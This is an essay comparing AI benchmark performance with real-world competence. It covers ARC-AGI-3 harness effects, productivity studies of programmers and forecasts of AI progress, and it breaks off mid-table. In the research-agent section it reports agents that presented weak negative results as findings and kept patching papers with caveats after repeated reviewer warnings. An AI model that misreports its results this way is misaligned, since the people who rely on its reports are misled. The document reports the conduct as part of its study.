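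The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Developers train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, and researchers then choose the same benchmarks because many models have results on them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The author considered Claude's uneven profile slight evidence for the contingent world. The money developers spend on training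 data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, although training on that data could also improve other skills.

The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has prepared a model for. In the deep world, a model that does well on known benchmarks should also do well on an unfamiliar task. In the contingent world, its results on popular benchmarks do not predict its performance on the new task well, even if those benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that could not have been in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so it is hard to say which tests would be unusual for a model.

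### Do models fail where people fail?

An AI model's skills are jagged when it does well at some tasks people find hard but fails at some tasks people find easy. To measure jaggedness, researchers have to compare models with people as well as with one another.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made such a comparison in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Across several families of LLMs, they found that models tended to have more trouble with questions that people found harder. But even the most advanced models they tested had no range of easy questions that people could trust them to answer without mistakes. The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer, and gave more wrong answers instead.

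This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that the difficulty of school mathematics problems for humans was almost no help in predicting ChatGPT 3.5's results on them. Part of the reason may be that human difficulty is a useful guide to a model's performance on some kinds of task but not others. Zhou and colleagues included additions, which take more steps for both people and models when the numbers are longer, whereas a school problem can be hard for a child because of a concept that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data.

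More recently, Li and colleagues asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, to estimate how hard exam questions would be for students. The technology news site The Decoder describes the study in *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. The correlation between the models' estimates and the real difficulty averaged less than 0.50, and GPT-5's was 0.34. On the American medical licensing exam, most models correctly answered the questions that human candidates failed most often. The models were hardly better than chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong themselves, so these predictions can't replace testing.

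The medical result shows that questions can be hard for people without being hard for a model. But a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors for the exam to be a good test of whether those errors fall mostly on the questions people find hard.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with people across a wider range of abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their tests draw on a standard psychological theory that places broad abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, below a general factor. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 just under 60%. Both did well in areas that depend on knowledge but scored near zero on storing new long-term memories. A person who scored 60% overall would rarely be completely unable to form new memories,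 so the total alone can mislead even in a comparison with human abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure how well systems handle tasks they have not prepared for. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

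These scores are not the share of games a model solved. For each level of a game, the score is

(human actions/AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs ten times as many actions as that player gets 1%, not 10%. A system that solved every level with about 26% more actions than the human would score roughly 63%. The foundation planned to stop systems at five times the human number of actions, and anyone who used all of them but solved every level would still score 4%. Under that limit, a score below 1% means that a model failed most of the test, and did not merely solve it slowly.

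Models improved quickly over the next six months:

| Model | Result reported | Official or Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the game's current state, passes on the model's action and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, which is the text it can draw on at a given moment. The same model's scores on the same day differed by 37 points between the two harnesses.

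OpenAI had already argued that GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score, 7.8%, was a memory problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% with its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But a tripled score implies a starting score of about 13%, which is higher than the official 7.8%, so the two settings may not account for the whole difference.

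Before these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol looked extremely jagged. OpenAI credited it with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can work out. Anyone who inferred from this score that the model could not discover rules would have been partly misled, because the model lost its reasons for each move after making it, which would make a person do badly too.

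The Provider Adapter score is not conclusive evidence of what the model can do by itself, because deciding what to remember may be part of learning a new game, and a person does this without special software. According to The Decoder, Chollet's answer is to rule out any harness built for the benchmark and allow general settings that are available to every user. This is reasonable for measuring what people can expect from the product, since they use the model and its software together. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

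With a harness hand-designed for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill belonged to the people who wrote the harness, as it did with Chollet's lookup table.

Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score to stronger reasoning, but the model's lead over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are what we would expect in the contingent world,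 although Ning's test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

Later results also show why it matters how a system reached its score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. In a separate contest for programs that can run offline, the winning team scored 72.56%. A program built to win this contest could get the same score as a model that people also use to write software, but we would have evidence of other abilities only for the model.

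Jaggedness can therefore be real and still be short-lived. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% about three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. People also look for such weaknesses. ARC Prize designed its games to be easy for humans and hard for AI, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. Results on these games prove that gaps exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common gaps are, because the games are not a random sample of tasks.

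### From image labellers to general-purpose models

Brooks's claim was almost guaranteed to be true of image labellers, because they could only output labels. His example no longer works for general-purpose models, which can describe his photograph and also answer questions about what shape a Frisbee is and whether a person can eat one. The general claim that AI skills do not come together is false of LLMs as a group, because an LLM that does better than others on one benchmark will probably do better on many others.

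However, the correlations support comparing one LLM with another, while Brooks was criticising comparisons between machines and people, so that part of his argument still has force. Even when a model and a person have the same score, the model may be far better in one area and far worse in another. The risk of misjudging the model is greatest on tasks unlike those its developers trained it for, where the evidence for a general ability is weakest.

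None of these studies tested physical skill. Brooks complained in 2015 that correctly labelling a baby did not enable a robot to pick one up, and a high correlation between mathematics and coding is no reason to think that robots can do it now. The benchmarks also consist mostly of self-contained tasks with checkable answers, whereas people at work often have to decide what the task is and whether the result is good enough.

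## Field studies of AI at work, set against expectations

Someone who sees an AI system do well on a coding benchmark may expect it to speed up a programmer's whole job, including navigating a project that other people wrote and getting colleagues to accept a change. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much AI helps people with real work, and some first asked people how much help they expected.

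AI can fall short of such expectations for three reasons. The system may lack an ability that the job requires. It may have the ability but use it unreliably, so that people have to check and repair its work. Or it may do its part well while the rest of the job takes as long as before. Only the first reason bears directly on competence, and therefore on Brooks's argument. If a translator finishes a book in half the usual time but the publisher still takes a year to print it, the delay is not evidence that the translator lacks ability.

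### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

The best-known comparison of expectations with results comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

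Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models of the time.

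The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 AI specialists to predict the result. The specialists worked at leading AI companies or in university computer science departments, and all the forecasters could earn money for accuracy. Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer when the programmers could use it:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
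|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| AI specialists' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone predicted. The AI specialists did no better than the economists, so in this case knowing about AI did not prevent an overestimate.

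The programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. They were free not to use it, so a programmer who knew exactly when it would help should have lost hardly any time. However, some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have accepted slower work in exchange.

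Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Programmers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it when it did not help. They knew their projects so well that it had little to offer them. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

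These explanations mostly concern unreliability and the work that surrounds programming. In a preliminary test, Becker and colleagues found that one of the same Claude models, working alone as an agent, could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects. But it typically left out documentation or tests that the project required, so programmers still had to bring the result up to the project's standard.

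### Why the slowdown is now history

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals included zero.

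METR considers even these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than it measured.

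The 2025 slowdown is therefore no guide to current tools, and METR has no firm figure to replace it. The original trial still shows that people can use a tool for many hours and remain wrong about whether it saves them time.

Programmers in the second experiment seem to have had some idea of where AI would help more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a forum author, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

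In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected this multiple to reach 2.5 a year later. METR suspects these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the trial had been.

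### Asking a chatbot to add two numbers

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on tasks so easy that it can almost certainly do them. For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,691 US adults for three experiments with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The easy tasks included adding 27 and 56 or naming one Olympic medallist. The harder versions, which involved adding seven numbers or naming five medallists, still took less than five minutes.

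In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and a sample of 1,001 were randomly assigned to do them with or without the chatbot. People predicted that the chatbot would cut the average time from 97 seconds to 41, a saving of about 56 seconds. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, from 94 to 86, which was not statistically significant. On the easy versions, people took 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without it.

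The chatbot could do these tasks. The researchers discarded 2.3% of the answers people gave with its help as wrong or careless, compared with 4.7% of the answers people gave alone. The time went into writing requests, which took about 49 seconds each, and dealing with replies, which took about 38 seconds each, although people pasted 41% of the requests straight from the instructions. The result applies to chatbots that people have to address in a separate box, and might not hold for a tool that corrects spelling as they type.

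Human projection does not explain this overestimate well. Yu and colleagues also asked people how much time they expected to save with help from another participant, whom the instructions described as highly intelligent. Participants expected to save only about 11 seconds, a fifth of what they expected from the chatbot. They were relying on a belief about machines, much like the participant in Vafa and colleagues' experiment who thought an LLM ought to know mathematics.

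Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, participants who had just done two tasks with it chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The chatbot users were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. They had used it for only a few minutes, but the programmers in METR's first trial kept the same belief after using AI for much longer.

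### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its programmers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per person within twelve months. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Earlier research gave little reason to think the programmers could reach the target. METR had measured a slowdown among programmers using AI, and a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers later found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most.

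The company reached the target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests. The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier figure. The target was not a forecast, but anyone who had based their expectations on METR's trial would have badly underestimated the increase at this company.

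Part of the increase may have had other causes. For their main estimate, He, Agarwal and colleagues compared programmers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, which suggested that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Using two other methods, they estimated that adopting AI raised output by only about 14% and 18% on average, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first adopted AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months.

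The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both rose. These findings are evidence against the possibility that programmers split their work into smaller pull requests because they knew managers were counting them. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers could not measure how much the additional code was worth.

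Conditions at the company were also unusually good, because programmers could use as much AI as they wanted and much of the code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. METR's first trial used only mature projects, which may help explain why its result was so different. The effect of experience is less clear. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research in which an AI coding tool helped newer and more junior programmers most, but at this company junior and senior engineers had similar gains.

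Reviewers became the bottleneck. Each had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the company turned to AI for much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality held up, but that figure would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

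### From code to software that people use

More code leads to more software only if the remaining steps keep pace. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. For programmers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the estimated increases were:

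| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, which the researchers measured by commits, thus rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a "weak-link" model, in which a product needs both code and human work such as reviewing, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If code and human effort count equally at one stage of production, and both start at 1, this value gives

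output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(-1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. On this account, the modest rise in releases is weak evidence of how well AI can program.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that AI writes longer code for the same result, or code that is not good enough to release, so the number of lines exaggerates what it achieved. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months, and more of the new apps failed to find even a small audience. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have had time to discover them.

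An earlier study also found that AI wrote a large share of code but raised output only slightly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in GitHub contributions. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised programmers' quarterly contributions by 3.6%.

Misjudging AI in either direction can reduce what people get from it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled a worker who divides limited time among projects and relies on AI for part of each. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI can then lower their total output. A worker who underrates it puts too much effort into each project and finishes fewer. That worker still gains when the AI improves, but more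 slowly. Qi and Wang derived these results mathematically and did not test them on real workers. They cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted they were not using their AI tools to the full.

### Research agents that could do the engineering

The clearest sign of a missing ability comes from a study of AI research, which many forecasts of very rapid progress assume AI will soon take over. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work through many steps on its own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. They could search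 the web, but the answers were not online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, which got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed approaches much like those of the human researchers, but they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

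They also handled their time and money badly. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and both finished with hours to spare and more than half their model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance. The reviewers noticed many of the problems the human authors later raised, but the agents added caveats to their papers when they needed to change their approach.

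The agents seem to have lacked the judgement to tell when a question was still unanswered and what to do about it. Unreliability does not explain their failure well, because dozens of warnings did not get them to start again, and neither does the surrounding work, because they did not have to wait for anyone. As Brooks would predict, someone who had watched only the engineering might have expected them to have that judgement, although plenty of good human engineers are poor researchers.

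The software around the model could have been at fault, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The result was similar. But the evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Other AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one at a workshop in 2025 and another at a major language-research conference that year, whose manuscript people helped prepare. Kirgis and colleagues give such acceptances little weight because reviewers disagree so often. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. This disagreement is also a reason to give little weight to a single reviewer's rejection, but here both reviewers were confident and the scores were near the bottom of the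 scale.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

LLMs have outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers worry that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading LLMs of the time.

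Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, 69% of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

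The reasons for the small benefit differed by task. LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for copying DNA they often supplied wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. These errors could reflect a missing ability, unreliability or poor questions from beginners, and the trial cannot separate these causes. Participants also had to learn manual skills, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

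Unlike the programmers in METR's first trial, the laboratory participants who used LLMs became less convinced, between the second week and the eighth, that LLMs were helping them. The participants without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

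## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

The beginners in the laboratory trial judged tools that already existed, but many forecasts about future AI are now old enough to check too. A forecaster can misjudge what a present system can do, when a more capable one will arrive, or how fast people will start using it. Brooks's argument is mainly about misjudging present systems. Inferring general ability from narrow performance can also distort a forecast of arrival, if someone takes one success as a sign that general intelligence is near. It can distort a forecast of use if they assume that a system that does one part of a job well will soon do the rest.

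### Forecasts drawn from one achievement

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". That year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They already had a program that proved theorems in logic, and they expected the range of problems machines could handle to grow quickly until it matched the range of the human mind.

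A computer did beat the world chess champion, but it took 39 years. As Brooks explained in 2015, computers were fast enough by the 1970s for programs using brute-force search to beat those that imitated how people said they chose their moves. Researchers then largely abandoned imitation, so the programs that now beat every human player lack the general abilities that Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a successful program to need.

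Garry Kasparov briefly inferred general intelligence from a computer's chess play. After losing a game to Deep Blue in 1996, he wrote in *Time* magazine that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table, because the way the machine gave up a pawn seemed to him wonderfully human. He later realised that it had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, and he went on to win that match. He lost the rematch in 1997, after which IBM retired the machine. *Newsweek* had billed the rematch as "The Brain's Last Stand", and many commentators treated the result as a verdict on the human mind.

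In 2011 IBM's Watson system beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues depend on puns and indirect hints. IBM then promoted Watson as a future adviser to doctors, since a machine that could find answers in a huge store of text might do the same with medical research. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks lists Watson with the metaverse and expert systems among past episodes of hype.

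A quiz clue has one short answer that somebody has already written down, whereas a patient's record may be incomplete and doctors may disagree about the best treatment. Watson's success at the quiz was therefore weak evidence that it would succeed in a hospital. Its failure there is equally weak evidence of what later systems such as LLMs can do in hospitals.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Neural networks had recently become very good at classifying images, and he inferred that they would also become good at reading scans and could therefore replace radiologists.

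Almost ten years later, hospitals use many AI tools to read scans, but they still employ radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence is partly fair, but his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if AI would also take over the rest of their work, such as talking to other doctors and deciding what a finding means for a particular patient.

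Watson's promoters and, briefly, Kasparov each credited a system with abilities it did not have. Overestimates are a clear majority of the famous misjudgements of existing systems, but that may only reflect which stories people like to repeat. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment estimated ChatGPT's overall success rate almost exactly, so the famous cases do not establish that people generally overrate the systems they see.

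### Expecting too little

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that there would never be a chess program that could beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would have to be generally intelligent, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

Hofstadter, like Newell, Shaw and Simon, believed that excellent chess requires general intelligence. Someone who believes this and expects strong chess programs soon will expect general intelligence soon too, while someone who thinks general intelligence is far off will conclude that strong chess programs are also far off. The same mistaken belief therefore produced an overestimate in 1958 and an underestimate in 1979. Hofstadter later said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, which is a clear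 case of the AI effect.

Specialists have also underestimated their own methods. Brooks recalled in 2015 that the main algorithm for training neural networks took thirty years to lead to deep learning, and that many researchers during that time were sure it had no future. He added that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. They could see what the small networks of their time could do, but they could infer little from this about much larger ones.

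### Brooks's own record

Brooks has himself made many predictions with specific dates, and some of his remarks about what AI could not do now look wrong. In his September 2017 essay, he wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He was arguing against the idea that AI would soon improve itself, and concluded that AI was a long way from writing AI systems better than people do.

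Brooks's description of AI in 2017 was reasonable, but later systems have largely closed the gap he pointed to. The agents in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did all the engineering for two AI research projects, which involves far more than understanding a page of code. In January 2026, Brooks acknowledged rapid progress in coding assistants. When he first used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist, but he wrote that specialised assistants no longer caused programmers that kind of trouble. He still called programming a narrow use. His conclusion about AI research has held up better, since the same agents wrote papers that the original authors rejected.

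Brooks had made bolder claims three years earlier in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay that appeared on Robohub. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, we would have AI with the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. He argued that a malevolent machine would need goals of its own, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo ours, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. Each of these seemed to him much harder than landing a winged robot on a branch, which researchers had only just managed.

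Brooks's forecast runs for centuries, so nobody can check it yet, but one of his supporting claims is easier to assess. He wrote that deep learning did little to help a machine know what makes a cat a cat, or that cats and dogs are more alike than either is like a salamander. LLMs are deep-learning systems, and they answer such questions easily. Brooks describes LLMs as producing something that sounds like an answer, so he could reply that a correct answer is not knowledge. That reply would protect his claim, but it would also mean that no answer from a machine could count as evidence against it.

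On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In the latest edition, from mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more ahead of their dates, which left 19 open. Five of these are things he does not expect before 2050. The statements that bear most on AI now stand as follows:

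| Brooks's statement | Year made | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program understands a one-page program as well as a beginning student | 2017 | True then, overtaken since |
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | 2018 | Right about the date, doubtful about the content |
| A deployed conversational agent will keep long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns by 2025 | 2018 | Too optimistic, by his own account |
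| No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | 2018 | Disputed |
| No driverless taxi service in 50 large US cities before 2028 | 2018 | Almost certain to stand |
| No robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028 | 2018 | Very likely to stand |
| No robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048 | 2018 | Too early to judge |
| No malevolent AI for a few hundred years | 2014 | Too early to judge |

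Brooks counts the arrival of LLMs in 2023 as the "next big thing" he had predicted, and notes that the key paper behind them had appeared in 2017, as he had also expected. This credit is generous, because he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs, and because LLMs extended deep learning rather than replacing it. As he explains in the same article, they are neural networks with many more layers than the earlier ones.

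The conversational agent has only partly arrived. Brooks accepts that ChatGPT does not fall into recognisable patterns, but he thinks an agent with long-term context would need something like a memory of past episodes, and probably a model that keeps updating. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored nearly zero on storing new long-term memories, which supports his view.

The disagreement over taxis is about what counts as driving. In January 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had not expected before 2032. He still does not count it, because the cars can get help from remote staff in unclear situations. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in the city, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm what to do. The requests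 piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. A passenger can see that a car drives well but can't tell how much help it needs, and during the power cut this difference between performance and competence had practical consequences. But people could order a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel eight years before the date Brooks gave in 2018.

His predictions about robots have held up so far and, if anything, were too optimistic. He had predicted that a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door in 2025 at the earliest, but in 2026 he knew of no such demonstration, repeatable or not. Nor had anyone shown him a home robot that could cope with clutter and a single step. A child can do these things, but robots have improved at them much more slowly than AI has improved at programming.

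Brooks says that his predictions held up pretty well and that he was a little too optimistic overall. This is less impressive than it sounds because of the form of the predictions. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is wrong only if it happens sooner, and counts as correct even if it happens in 2060 or never. Brooks can therefore be marked wrong for being too pessimistic, but hardly ever for being too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. They were below 8.5% in 2025, and Brooks scores the prediction as right while calling the date "probably wildly optimistic".

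Other sceptics benefit from the same asymmetry. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. For 2026 he predicted that there would be no artificial general intelligence and that home robots would be mostly demonstrations. In any given year, most possible large changes don't happen, so someone who always predicts against them will usually be right but will miss every change that does happen.

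### Forecasts of benchmark scores

People remember Hinton's remark and Simon's chess prediction because they were wrong, so we cannot use such cases to estimate how often forecasts fail or in which direction. That requires forecasts collected before the outcome and scored afterwards. Most such forecasts about AI concern benchmarks.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began a series of contests to forecast AI scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning that forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely.

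Accounts differ on whose forecasts were worst. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the superforecasters underestimated progress most and continued to do so in the second year, while machine-learning researchers improved. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the most accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, but the sentence it quotes in support is only about progress being faster than "forecasters expected". The results of a larger tournament also fit the first account better.

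The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran that tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that later occurred:

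| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
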